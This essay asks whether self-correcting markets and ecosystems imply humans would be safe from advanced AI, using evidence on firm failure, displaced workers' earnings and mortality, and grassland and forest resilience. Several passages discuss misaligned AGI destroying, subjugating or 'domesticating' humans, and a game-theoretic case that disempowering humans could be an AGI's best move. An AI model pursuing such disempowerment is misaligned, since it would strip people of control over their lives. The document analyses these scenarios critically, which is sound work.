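# When a system recovers but its members do not: firms, species, draft horses and the place of humans

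## What does it mean for a system to survive when its members do not?

Markets and ecosystems are the standard examples of order without a controller. No central authority sets how much coffee a city drinks or how many owls live in a wood, yet shortages usually ease and animal numbers usually recover after a bad year because of feedback. When frost destroys part of a coffee harvest, the price rises. Some drinkers then switch to tea, growers elsewhere sell their stocks and plant more bushes, and the price falls again. When a mild winter fills a wood with mice, the owls raise more young, and the extra owls reduce the number of mice.

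A system here is a set of interacting members, such as firms, workers, species, horses or human populations, with some measurable overall property. The aggregate is the overall quantity people use to judge whether the system has recovered, such as an economy's output or a grassland's biomass (the total weight of its living matter). Self-correction is feedback that pushes the aggregate back after a disturbance, without a central controller. An equilibrium is a state with no internal pressure to change. In a market, it is the set of prices at which supply equals demand.

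The coffee market has recovered, though the growers who lost their bushes to the frost may have sold their land in the meantime. Recovery here concerns prices and quantities, and neither self-correction nor equilibrium is defined in terms of particular growers. This difference between what happens to a system and what happens to its members matters for an argument about artificial intelligence (AI).

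### The argument from self-correction

Several writers point to self-correcting systems as a reason to doubt that advanced AI would end in catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

1. Markets and ecosystems have no controller, yet they correct disturbances.
2. An economy that contains advanced AI would be a system of this kind.
3. So such an economy would correct the disturbances that AI causes.
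4. So humans would be safe.

The numbered form is a reconstruction, since each writer discussed here supplies only part of it. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, comes closest to stating all of it. His article, in the magazine Reason, reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligent machine, one that surpasses human intelligence, would kill everyone. Chilson objects that they mistake a lack of complete understanding for a lack of control. He points out that nobody designed markets or fully understands them, yet they have brought "unprecedented prosperity, not existential catastrophe". A superintelligent AI would have to act among markets, societies and ecosystems, which would "constrain the AI through feedback". He adds that there is no shortcut to predicting such systems accurately, so even a very capable planner could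 not steer them at will. This also counts against his argument, since no one could steer such a system towards keeping people in it. Chilson does not rely on self-correction alone, and also wants governance that deals with misuse, cybersecurity and economic disruption.

Albrecht (2026) makes the market half of the case most clearly in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a widely read scenario by the firm Citrini Research. In that scenario, AI displaces office workers, they spend less, companies automate further to save money, and nothing naturally stops the spiral. Albrecht answers that prices would stop it. As the supply of a service grows, its price falls and buyers want more of it. He leaves open whether any particular software company survives, and notes that one company's lost revenue is its customers' saving. His claim is about the economy as a whole, and the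 danger he considers is a depression, which is far less severe than extinction.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the ecological half of this question. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals diverge from those of its makers. According to the essay, powerful agents with conflicting goals mostly settle into mutualism, where each side gains from the other (people and bees), avoidance (people and jellyfish) or indifference (people and plankton). The essay argues that because such relations vastly outnumber exterminations, AGI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. But counting only the relations that exist today leaves out species that a stronger neighbour has already wiped out, which makes coexistence look more common than it has been. The essay also acknowledges that people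 were indifferent to many of the species they eradicated.

One line of criticism denies that correction would take place at all. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who describes himself as a lover of markets, argues that prices do not account for the risk of extinction from AI, because they respond to costs that somebody pays. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can bargain with the baker. If smoke covers a whole city, bargaining fails, but a city or national government can step in. When the harm is global, arrives late and divides expert opinion, neither bargaining nor any government is well placed to address it, and firms that slow down lose business to those that do not. On this view, the market is a source of the disturbance, and its ordinary feedback makes matters worse.

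Others rely on the AIs to correct one another. In *Contemplating artificial intelligence*, the science-fiction author David Brin (2026) hopes that separate AIs will compete and hold one another accountable, as rivals do in markets, democracy and science, though he expects that keeping them truly separate will be hard. In an earlier version of his idea, great minds competed politely under civil rules. *Friendlier AI through politics* objects that such AIs have already given up force against one another. Someone would have to build that restraint into them first, and doing so is a large part of the problem that the competition was supposed to solve.

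Even if the economy does correct itself, it does not follow that humans are safe, because the corrected economy might not include them. Albrecht points out that every dollar of output is, by definition, income to someone, so output cannot vanish into machines. If labour's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, as in the Citrini scenario, the difference would go to the owners of capital. This is correct as accounting, but it would remain correct even if very few people were among the recipients. Likewise, Brin's competing AIs could keep one another in check without people being part of the arrangement.

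A system can even reach equilibrium by removing a member. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, models humans and misaligned AGI as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The article argues that, by default, each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, and that the law could change this by giving AIs certain rights. This result depends on how the game is set up, and a different set-up would give a different equilibrium, but it is enough to show that a system can reach equilibrium without humans being all right.

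### Returning and persisting

Ecologists have faced the same ambiguity. Holling (1973) begins *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* by distinguishing between asking whether individuals, populations and species are still present and asking how constant their numbers are. Holling thought ecology had inherited a preference for constancy from physics, and that this drew attention away from extinction.

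Holling therefore separated two properties. Stability is the ability of a system to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist, with the same relationships between the populations in the system. Some ecologists still use "resilience" for the speed of return. Holling later distinguished engineering resilience (quick return) from ecological resilience (persistence) in the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). In this report, "resilience" means persistence, the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and continue as the same kind of system.

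His main illustration is the spruce budworm, an insect of the spruce and fir forests of eastern Canada, which has had six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, predators and parasites keep the budworm very rare, while balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch until the forest fills with mature fir. If several unusually dry years follow in a row, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators and parasites can kill it. It kills the mature fir over large areas but leaves most of the spruce and all of the birch alive. With its food gone, the budworm population collapses, predators and parasites keep it rare again, and young fir and spruce grow up in the gaps.

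This forest does badly if judged by how quickly and smoothly it recovers, but very well if judged by whether it persists. Holling argued that it persists because of its violent swings. Without the budworm outbreaks, fir would crowd out spruce and birch, and without young trees replacing old ones, the budworm would run out of food. All these species are still there after three centuries, and the system has lasted because individual trees died and were replaced.

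The forest is also a favourable case, because each kind of member comes back. Holling described other systems that settled into a different state. He used the term "domain of attraction" for the range of conditions from which a system returns to a given equilibrium. A system pushed outside that range moves towards a different equilibrium. On dry cattle ranges in the western United States, grazing and fire prevention let shrubs and trees such as mesquite invade the grass. A 17-year experiment showed that once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back. In Holling's phrase, such a system persists "in a changed configuration", with plants still living on the land and using the rain, but no longer mainly grass.

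The boundary can also come closer without any visible sign. Catches of lake trout in Lake Michigan varied around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed, and the trout were nearly extinct by the 1950s. The probable trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that was still scarce there at the time. Holling concluded that decades of heavy fishing had reduced the trout population's capacity to absorb a new source of death, and that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not arrived. Four decades of steady catches were good evidence that the fishery could absorb the shocks it had already met, but poor evidence about how it would respond to a new predator. The same concern applies to using the record of past markets to predict future ones.

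### Resilience of what, to what?

In 2001 Carpenter, Walker and colleagues argued in *From Metaphor to Measurement* that anyone assessing resilience must state which configuration of the system is of interest and which disturbances it has to withstand. The assessment must also specify the time scale, because what makes a system more resilient in one period can make it less resilient in the next. For example, iron axes helped early farming societies to clear forest and feed themselves, until so little forest remained that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil.

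They also insisted that resilience can be undesirable. Polluted water supplies and dictatorships, for example, can be highly resilient. A lake can sustain itself in either a clear or a murky state. When phosphorus, the nutrient that feeds algae, is scarce in the water, oxygen stays plentiful near the bottom and iron compounds hold phosphorus in the sediment, so the lake remains clear. When phosphorus is abundant, algae flourish, die and sink. Their decay uses up the oxygen, the iron compounds break down, and the released phosphorus feeds more algae, so the lake remains murky. After a disturbance, the murky state can return as dependably as the clear one.

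Carpenter and colleagues also examine the resilience of wool production in the rangelands of western New South Wales, Australia. Pastoralists displaced the Aboriginal peoples there in the late nineteenth century, and wool has been the main product ever since. They find that wool production has lasted through droughts and price slumps, with a good deal of outside help from imported finance, subsidies and a price support scheme. The system survived in terms of wool production, but that does not show what happened to the displaced peoples, whose burning had kept the land open and grassy.

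Under the same rule, a defender of the self-correction argument must choose what "the economy" means. If it means total output or a working price system, there have been many recoveries, but they imply nothing about how people fare. If it means an economy in which people in general live well, then human safety follows almost by definition, but there is less evidence of recovery, because a recovery of output that left some people ruined no longer counts as a clear success. The defender must also specify the disturbance. Most of the shocks from which markets have recovered were bad harvests, wars, financial panics, or machines that took over some human tasks and left many others. Advanced AI might be a substitute (something that can take over another member's function) for human workers across most of what they do, and past recoveries provide little evidence about what would happen then.

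### Members, kinds and roles

Losses inside a surviving system differ in what remains afterwards. Sometimes one member ends and others of its kind carry on, as when a court dissolves a bankrupt firm or budworm kills a single fir. Sometimes a whole kind ends, as when a species dies out. Sometimes a kind loses its role but lives on. Albrecht remarks in *You are not a horse* that horses had basically one job. Horses still exist, although they stopped pulling ploughs.

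These losses can occur separately. In Lake Erie, the mayfly *Hexagenia*, once the dominant animal of the lake bed, almost disappeared and worms largely replaced it. The lake kept a community of bottom-dwellers but lost most of one kind. One loss can also lead to another. Where someone pays for a member's upkeep (a horse's feed, a person's subsistence) only in return for its work, the loss of that role threatens the kind's numbers.

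An argument that answers concerns about one of these losses may not address the others. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the end of a kind, while the Citrini scenario describes the end of many roles. Albrecht's point about prices is a reply to the Citrini scenario. The failure of firms is the most familiar evidence that markets can thrive even as they lose members, but it is an imperfect model for either loss, because a firm is an arrangement among people who are still there after it dissolves.

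### Four things that "including humans" could mean

The missing premise, that the corrected state includes humans, is ambiguous. It could mean that some people are alive, that about as many are alive as before, or that people have a decent standard of living. It could also mean that people keep influence over outcomes, so that they can still command resources and change decisions that affect them; losing this ability is called disempowerment.

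Each of these demands can be met while others are not. A remnant population would meet the demand that some people survive, and billions of destitute people would meet the demand about numbers. People could also be comfortable without having influence, and *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* comes close to recommending this. The essay describes an AGI that keeps people in something like domestication because they may prove useful, and it compares them to Bengal cats, which no longer have to look for food. It does not count this as a catastrophe. Yet its aim is to show that AGI would probably not subjugate humanity, and a population that another party farms for its own purposes is hard to tell from a subjugated one. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by contrast, treats permanent disempowerment, along with destruction, as an outcome to prevent.

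How strong the premise needs to be depends on the claim it is meant to answer or support. The survival of some people would be enough to answer the prediction that everyone dies. "Humans would be safe" is a stronger claim, because most people who heard it would expect to keep at least their lives and a livelihood. Even a guarantee about population size or average living standards would fall short of this, because those are also aggregates. A population can stay at eight billion, and its average income can recover, while some people starve and others replace them.

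## What happens to firms and their workers when a market corrects itself?

Firms fail all the time in market economies, and economists usually treat these failures as part of the correction. Suppose five factories make chairs, and a sixth opens with machines that halve the cost of making one. The price of chairs falls until the oldest factory loses money on every chair it sells. Its owners can cover the losses for a while from savings or loans. Eventually they miss a payment to a bank or a supplier, which is a default. Unless the creditors agree to wait, the case usually goes to bankruptcy court.

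US law offers two main routes from there. In a reorganisation, the factory keeps running while its creditors accept less money, later payment, or shares in the business instead of repayment. In a liquidation, a trustee sells the buildings and machines and pays the creditors in an order set by law. Shareholders receive anything left over, but there is usually nothing left. The other factories take over the customers, buy some of the machines cheaply and hire some of the workers. People can now buy more chairs than before at a lower price, so the chair market has corrected itself, even if some workers still have no job.

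### Creative destruction

The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process "creative destruction" in 1942. New products and methods keep arriving and ruin businesses that depend on the old ones. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) quotes his description of it as "the essential fact of capitalism". On this view, preventing firms from failing would also prevent much of the improvement that makes people richer.

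Caballero and Hammour turned the idea into a model in *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (1994). An industry consists of production units, each a fixed combination of workers and machines. Each unit uses the best technique available when it is built, and never improves. If A is the unit's output, P is the price of its product, and its running costs (including wages) equal 1, then its profit is P × A − 1. As newer units with a higher A start up, P falls. An older unit's A stays the same, so its profit shrinks, and its owner scraps it when the profit reaches zero. For example, a unit that makes 2 chairs earns a profit of 0.2 when the price is 0.6, and closes when the price falls to 0.5. A newer unit that makes 3 chairs still earns a profit of 0.5 at that price.

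Workers appear in this model only as part of the running costs. The model has no variable for where they go after their unit closes, so the industry's equilibrium does not depend on what happens to them.

### How often firms disappear

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 companies whose shares traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Half of a typical group of companies died within about ten years. Estimates of that time ranged from 7 to 12 years, and the lowest came from a method that excluded companies still alive at the end of the period.

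A company's risk of death also hardly depended on its age. One that had been on the market for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for ten. In people, by contrast, an adult's risk of dying rises steeply with age.

Most of these deaths were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of them, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%, with most of the rest recorded as "other" or "unlisted". Daepp and colleagues point out that a company that disappears in a merger often persists as part of another organisation. Its factories may keep making the same things with the same staff, so a half-life of ten years is a poor measure of how often production stops or people lose their jobs.

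Most firms never sell shares to the public, and new ones disappear quickly too. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports the news outlet Axios's analysis of official data. Of private firms founded in March 2019, 51.6% were still operating five years later. Among firms founded since 1994, about a third lasted ten years, a fifth 20 years and 13% 30 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) gives a similar ten-year survival rate, by 2023, for establishments (single places of business, such as a shop or factory).

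Employment can hold up much better than the number of businesses. By March 2017, only 18.0% of the US establishments that had opened in March 1994 were still in business, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Yet the survivors provided 56.1% as many jobs as the whole group had at the start. The average establishment in the group started with 7.3 employees, and the average survivor had about 23. Opening and expanding establishments also create jobs, adding 7.8 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, before subtracting those lost elsewhere, according to the bureau's *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026).

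### How much the replacement of businesses adds

Foster and colleagues measured how much this turnover contributes to productivity. They used census records of individual US manufacturing plants from 1977 and 1987, and calculated each industry's productivity as a weighted average:

industry productivity = sum over all plants of (plant's share of output × plant's productivity)

An industry's average productivity can rise because existing plants improve, because more productive plants gain market share, or because new plants are more productive than those that closed. The last effect is the contribution of net entry.

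Multifactor productivity, which compares output with all inputs combined, grew by about 10% over the decade in the average industry. Net entry accounted for 25% or 26% of that growth, depending on the method. The estimate for improvements within plants that stayed open is less dependable, at 48% by one method and 65% by the other. Net entry also accounted for 29–31% of growth in labour productivity (output per hour or per worker).

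The share of productivity growth due to net entry was larger in downturns. Plants that closed between 1987 and 1992, for example, had produced only 13% of output in 1987, and plants that opened in that period produced 12% in 1992. But the new plants were about 7% more productive than the closed ones had been, while overall productivity grew by 3.3%.

These figures divide up the growth that took place, but they do not show how much growth there would have been if the weaker plants had stayed open. They also cover plants rather than firms, so a company that closes one of its ten factories contributes to exit without failing. Foster and colleagues say that the process has losers, including the owners of failed businesses and the workers who lose their jobs. These are often not the people who gain from cheaper goods.

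Workers can also lose their jobs when their plant stays open. In the steel industry, output per hour rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987. By one of the two methods of calculation, 93% of that rise came from plants that stayed open, many of which had shed thousands of workers. The average steelworker's mill had 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985. Across US manufacturing, only about 20% of the jobs that disappeared in a typical year were at plants that closed.

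### Do recessions remove the right firms?

If a market improves when firms fail, recessions might do some good by closing the weakest ones. Caballero and Hammour used their model to examine when this would happen. When demand falls, an industry can either build fewer new units or scrap more old ones. If building costs the same at any speed, investors build fewer units until demand recovers, and the recession does not force old ones to close. If building quickly costs more, investors spread construction out over time, so new units keep opening during the recession and more of the old ones become unprofitable and close.

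US manufacturing looks more like the second case, because job losses vary much more over the business cycle than job creation does. In the American car industry during the Great Depression, for example, some plants used mass production while others still relied on skilled craftsmen. Between 1929 and 1931, 60 plants closed, but 13 new ones opened. Most of the closures were among the smaller, less productive craft plants, and most were permanent. Caballero and Hammour call this "cleansing", but warn that it does not make recessions desirable.

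Their later work was more pessimistic. In *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, they concluded that recessions reduce the total amount of restructuring when the following years are included, and that this is probably costly for society. Even after a burst of closures, the economy can end up replacing less of its old capacity than it would have without the recession.

Recessions can also close good firms. A young, productive business may fail because no bank will lend to it, while an older and less productive rival survives on its savings. In *Credit Frictions and the Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, Osotimehin and Pappadà modelled this problem and found that recessions still raised average productivity, but by less than they would have if credit had been easy to get. In an earlier draft, they found that tight credit destroyed too many firms and deepened the loss of output, even though the average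 productivity of the survivors rose. That average is thus a poor guide to how well the economy came through, because it can rise when less productive firms close, even if no surviving firm has become more productive.

The recession that began in the United States at the end of 2007 did less than earlier ones to shift jobs from less productive businesses to more productive ones. According to *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, the movement of jobs between businesses slowed, and the moves that did occur raised productivity by less. As unemployment rose, the gap in closure rates between the least and most productive establishments narrowed, so being productive protected a business less than usual.

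In 2008 the failure of members also threatened the system. When a chair factory closes, its rivals gain customers, but when a bank fails, other banks may lose the money they have lent to it. If the failing bank sells its assets in a hurry, it also lowers the value of similar assets at healthy banks. People who cannot tell which bank will fail next then withdraw their money from sound ones.

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, a fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and ordinary companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans had trouble borrowing. The US government guaranteed the funds, rescued the insurer AIG and put public money into banks. The economy later recovered, but this is weak evidence that markets correct themselves, because governments and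 central banks had intervened to stop the failures from spreading.

### A firm's death and a person's

The main weakness in comparing firms with humans is that a firm's owners and workers outlive it. Societies can tolerate the failure of firms because these people can usually do something else.

Owners get much of their protection from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. Someone who invests $10,000 in a chair factory can lose the $10,000, but the factory's creditors cannot take her house. The creditors bear the rest of the loss. Many small-business owners have less protection because their banks make them promise to repay loans personally. Even then, personal bankruptcy can cancel many of their debts and let them start again.

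Workers have no equivalent rule to cap their losses. An investor can also spread her money over a hundred firms, but a worker usually has one job, and the skills she learned there may be worth less elsewhere. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) measured how job loss affects such workers' earnings, using quarterly records for a 5% sample of employees in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. It focused on people who left a firm between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there, and compared them with similar workers who stayed.

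Firms may dismiss their least productive staff first, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of losing a job. Jacobson and colleagues therefore looked separately at workers who left firms where employment had fallen by more than 30% from its peak, because such firms were shedding workers of all kinds. Six years after leaving, these workers still earned $1,500 less per quarter than they would have otherwise, a loss equal to 25% of their old earnings. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. Workers who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years.

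The earnings of workers who lost their jobs began to fall about three years beforehand, and workers who stayed at the troubled firms also fell somewhat behind workers elsewhere. Manufacturing workers who had to leave manufacturing lost 38% of their earnings, compared with about 20% for those who found another manufacturing job. These figures cover only people who found work again, because the sample was limited to workers with some earnings in every calendar year.

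Some economists question whether job loss itself causes such large and lasting earnings losses, and *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement* cites several of their studies. The choice of comparison group also matters. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2016) examines that choice, but it still describes a well-established body of research that finds large losses lasting as long as 20 years.

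Losing a job probably shortens some workers' lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the same kind of Pennsylvania records to death records up to 2006. Among men who had held their jobs for years, death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after a mass layoff, and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose an average of one to one and a half years of life. Death rates at that age are low, so the great majority of these men survived.

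Firms might lay off workers who are already ill, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting everyone who had worked there whether or not they lost their job. They found an effect in the same direction. Men whose earnings fell further also tended to have larger increases in mortality. The fall in average earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the long-term effect, although Sullivan and von Wachter could not separate out the effect of losing health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer.

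Average death rates, however, tend to fall during recessions. Sullivan and von Wachter see this as consistent with their findings. A slowdown may give the average worker more time for exercise and rest without much loss of lifetime income. The long-serving workers in their study lost a lasting part of their income and gained no free time to make up for it. A government that looked only at the national death rate could conclude that the recession had been good for health, even though these men were dying earlier.

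Public insurance probably reduces the harm of losing a job. European workers often have health cover that does not depend on employment, and their earnings usually fall by less when they lose a job. Sullivan and von Wachter report higher mortality for up to four years in Sweden, a somewhat higher risk of death in Norway, and no such effect in Finland. But insurance does not remove the risk. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that losing a job when a firm closed raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or six extra deaths per 1,000 men. The likely causes were stress and changes in lifestyle.

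Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). About a third lost them because a plant or company had closed or moved. In January 2026, 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Some had lost their jobs only weeks earlier, so more will probably find work. But among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

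How well people recover depends on the jobs available around them. In Jacobson and colleagues' study, workers from the Pittsburgh area, where unemployment averaged 13.5% in 1982 and 1983, lost $700 more per quarter in the long run than workers from the Philadelphia area, where it averaged 8.5%. Both groups could still look for work in other towns and industries. If AI reduced the demand for human work in most industries at once, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to. Limited liability would still protect the shareholders of a failed firm, but its workers would have to rely on savings, family or public support.

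## How can an ecosystem stay stable while its species fluctuate and disappear?

Workers usually outlive the firm that employed them, but when one species replaces another, the displaced plants or animals die or fail to reproduce. Markets and ecosystems can both hold a steady total while their members change, but the change is therefore harsher in ecosystems. Ecosystems are also easier to experiment on, because a researcher can sow a field with a chosen number of species and weigh what grows.

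Ecologists often measure steadiness as temporal stability:

temporal stability = mean ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the yearly values typically lie from their mean. A meadow that produces 80, 100 and 120 grams of plants per square metre in three successive years has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so its temporal stability is 100/20, or 5. If it had produced 90, 100 and 110 grams, its temporal stability would be 10. The same formula works for the whole meadow or for a single species in it, and one result can rise while the other falls. Neither measures resilience in Holling's sense, because a system can fluctuate widely and still persist.

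### The Cedar Creek experiment

Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, recounts ecologists' decades-long dispute over whether ecosystems with more species are more stable. Charles Elton proposed in 1958 that they are. In the early 1970s Robert May showed that in mathematical models of competing species, adding species made the equilibrium less stable. May also suggested, in the afterthoughts to his 1973 book, that whole ecosystems might be steadier than the populations in them, but most ecologists overlooked the remark.

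Some of the first field evidence came from 207 grassland plots in Minnesota, where adding different amounts of nitrogen had changed the number of plant species. Plots with more species held up better in a severe drought in 1988 and varied less from year to year. But nitrogen affects more than the number of species, so critics could offer other explanations.

Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, avoided this problem by controlling the number of species directly. They sowed 168 plots, each nine metres square, in a field at Cedar Creek in Minnesota with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial species. They chose each plot's species at random from a pool of 18, so the richer plots did not systematically favour any particular plant. They weeded the plots three or four times a year and burned them every spring. Each August from 1996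 to 2005 they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation, and from 2001 they also sorted one strip per plot by species. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the decade, so the plots were exposed to large changes in weather.

Total plant biomass above ground was, on average, about 70% more stable in the most diverse plots than in plots with a single species, after allowing for a gradual upward trend in the more diverse plots. The pattern held whether the researchers measured stability over two, five or ten years. But the more species a plot contained, the more each one fluctuated relative to its own mean.

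Diversity may take years to stabilise total biomass. When researchers in a different experiment imposed an eight-week drought on plots with varying numbers of species, the diverse plots lost as large a share of their biomass as the others. Tilman and colleagues suggest that diversity has varying effects in the short run but is stabilising in the long run. At Cedar Creek, people also weeded the plots to keep out new species. The experiment therefore tested how the number of species affects total biomass, but not whether an untended field would have kept those species.

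### Why the total is steadier than its parts

Tilman and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first is averaging. If species have good and bad years at different times, their fluctuations partly cancel out in the total, as gains and losses do in a portfolio of shares. The second is higher yield. If a mixture of species produces more than one species alone, a fluctuation of the same size is a smaller fraction of the total. The third is compensation between competitors, in which a bad year for one plant leaves more water and light for the others.

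The data supported averaging and higher yield as explanations for stability. Between 2001 and 2005, plots with 16 species had 180% more biomass on average than plots with one. Compensation did not grow stronger as the number of species rose, so it could not explain why plots with more species were steadier.

How much averaging helps depends on how a species' fluctuations change with its abundance. Ecologists describe this with a formula:

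variance = c × (mean biomass)^z

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and c is a constant. At Cedar Creek, z was 1.6. Suppose a meadow averages 16 units of biomass, whether it contains one species or 16 equally common ones, and let c equal 1. Suppose too that the species vary independently, so the variance of the total is the sum of their variances.

| | One species alone | Total of 16 species | Each of the 16 species |
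|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Variance | 84.4 | 16 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 9.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Temporal stability | 1.74 | 4 | 1 |

The total is about 2.3 times as stable with 16 species as with one (4 ÷ 1.74), but the stability of each species has fallen by about 43%, from 1.74 to 1. Both results come from the same assumptions. When a species becomes rarer, its swings shrink proportionally less than its mean. It therefore fluctuates more relative to its mean, even as its swings become too small to disturb the total much.

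Any value of z between 1 and 2 gives this combination of a steadier total and less steady members. As in the grassland, average z fell within this range in British insect surveys that Tilman cites, at 1.8 across 97 aphid species and 1.5 across 263 moth species.

Higher yield strengthens the effect. If the 16 species together have 2.8 times the biomass of one species alone, as at Cedar Creek, the same calculation makes the total about 2.8 times as stable. The measured improvement of 70% is much smaller than either calculation predicts. The calculation explains the direction of the two changes better than their size because it assumes that species are equally common and vary independently. In real plots, some species are far more common than others, and plants that share the same weather do not vary independently.

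Compensation's small contribution fits the model in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability* (Loreau and de Mazancourt, 2013), where competition between species makes their total biomass slightly less stable. The species in the model differ only in how they respond to the environment. Stronger competition often makes them fluctuate less in step, but it also makes each one fluctuate more, and these two effects on the total cancel exactly. Competition reduces stability overall because it also lowers the total biomass, so chance births and deaths matter more.

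In this model, the total stays steadier because the species respond differently to the environment. A wet spring that suits one plant may hold back another, whether or not they compete. Loreau and de Mazancourt found that weaker competition and differences in how quickly species respond can also help.

### When other species fill the gap

A species that fluctuates widely around a low mean comes closer to zero in a bad year. If it disappears, the total biomass may hardly change. If one of the 16 species in the example dies out and the other 15 take over its share of the biomass, the same formula gives a fall of only about 2% in the stability of the total. When only two species are left, losing one lowers that stability by about 19%. Someone who watched only the total would have little warning during the early losses.

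This assumes that the survivors take over the missing share. A long experiment on desert rodents near Portal, Arizona, tests that assumption. Since 1977, researchers have kept kangaroo rats, the largest and most dominant of the local seed-eaters, out of some plots with fences whose holes let only smaller rodents through. In *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, Diaz and Ernest (2022) estimated each animal's energy use from its weight and calculated how much of the energy that kangaroo rats would have used went to smaller rodents instead.

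From 1988 to 1997, the smaller rodents made up for only 18% of the energy use lost when the kangaroo rats were gone, because they lacked the traits needed to live as kangaroo rats do. *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization* (Ernest and Brown, 2001) reports that almost 20 years passed before a replacement, Bailey's pocket mouse, moved in from the surrounding region. This mouse is close to a kangaroo rat in size. From 1997 to 2010, the smaller rodents made up for 58% of the lost energy use.

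But the pocket mouse became scarce around 2010, after a period of poor plant growth, and the site had two severe droughts in the following decade. Compensation fell to 28%, which was not clearly different from the level before the pocket mouse arrived. The mouse still lived in the area, but it prefers shrubbier ground than kangaroo rats do, and Diaz and Ernest think the site had only ever been marginal habitat for it. A species that substitutes well for another can stop doing so when conditions change.

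By then the loss of the kangaroo rats also mattered less. On plots they could still enter, their share of rodent energy use had fallen from 92% before 1997 to about 70%. The grassland was turning into shrubland, which gives smaller rodents more cover from predators. As a result, rodents on the plots without kangaroo rats used about 50% as much energy as those on the other plots between 2010 and 2020, up from 30% before 1997, although the other species were making up for barely more of the loss than before.

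Unexpected species can fill the role of those that disappear. On New Zealand's North Island, ship rats and a recently arrived bird took over some of the pollination that native vertebrates did before they died out there, according to *Invasive rats and recent colonist birds partially compensate for the loss*.

The number of species in an ecosystem can also stay fairly constant while many of the species change. *Regulation of diversity* (Brown, Ernest and colleagues, 2001) reports this pattern in 22 years of rodent counts at Portal and 50 years of bird surveys in northern Michigan, and a similar one for plant families in about 10,000 years of pollen from two European sites. About half of the bird species present in Michigan at the start were missing from at least one later survey. New arrivals made up for the species that disappeared, but this required steady resources and a surrounding region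 that could supply newcomers. An isolated island or nature reserve may have no such supply.

### Forests after the American chestnut

The American chestnut is a large modern example of replacement. A fungus that reached New York in about 1904 killed roughly four billion of these trees within a few decades, according to *Scaling approaches and macroecology provide a foundation for assessing ecological resilience* (Enquist, Erwin and colleagues, 2024). Oaks, maples and other trees grew into the gaps, so the land stayed forested.

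Karban and Karban (2024), in *Floristic changes following the chestnut blight may be delayed for decades*, followed this process in a canyon in Virginia. Before the blight, a survey recorded chestnut and red oak as the most common canopy trees, at 15.2% each. By 1977 chestnut had fallen to zero, red oak had risen to 21.6%, and sugar maple had risen from 12.5% to 18.8%. Part of each increase comes from dropping chestnut from the total. Without chestnut, red oak's share before the blight would have been 17.9%. The forest in 1977 looked much like the old one without the chestnuts, and many researchers concluded that losing them had little effect on the rest of the forest.

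That conclusion may have been premature. When Karban and Karban returned in 2021, red oak had dropped to 13.6% and hemlock from 11.4% to 2.9%, while red maple had risen from 1.1% to 10.5%. They could not tell how much the chestnut's disappearance had contributed to these changes. Introduced insects had attacked the hemlocks and oaks, deer had multiplied in many eastern forests, and the climate had warmed. The forest had also not burned since 1930, which favours maple and birch. The blight may have contributed to the lack of fire, because chestnut was among the most flammable trees in the forest.

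The chestnut, which once shared dominance of the canopy, survives as a shrub and is slowly dying out. The blight fungus leaves the roots alive, and they send up new shoots, but it kills each shoot at five or six metres, before the shoot can reproduce. In 1977 Karban and Karban found 176 sampling points with sprouts in 20 hours of searching. A 40-hour search of the same places in 2021 found 42 sprouts.

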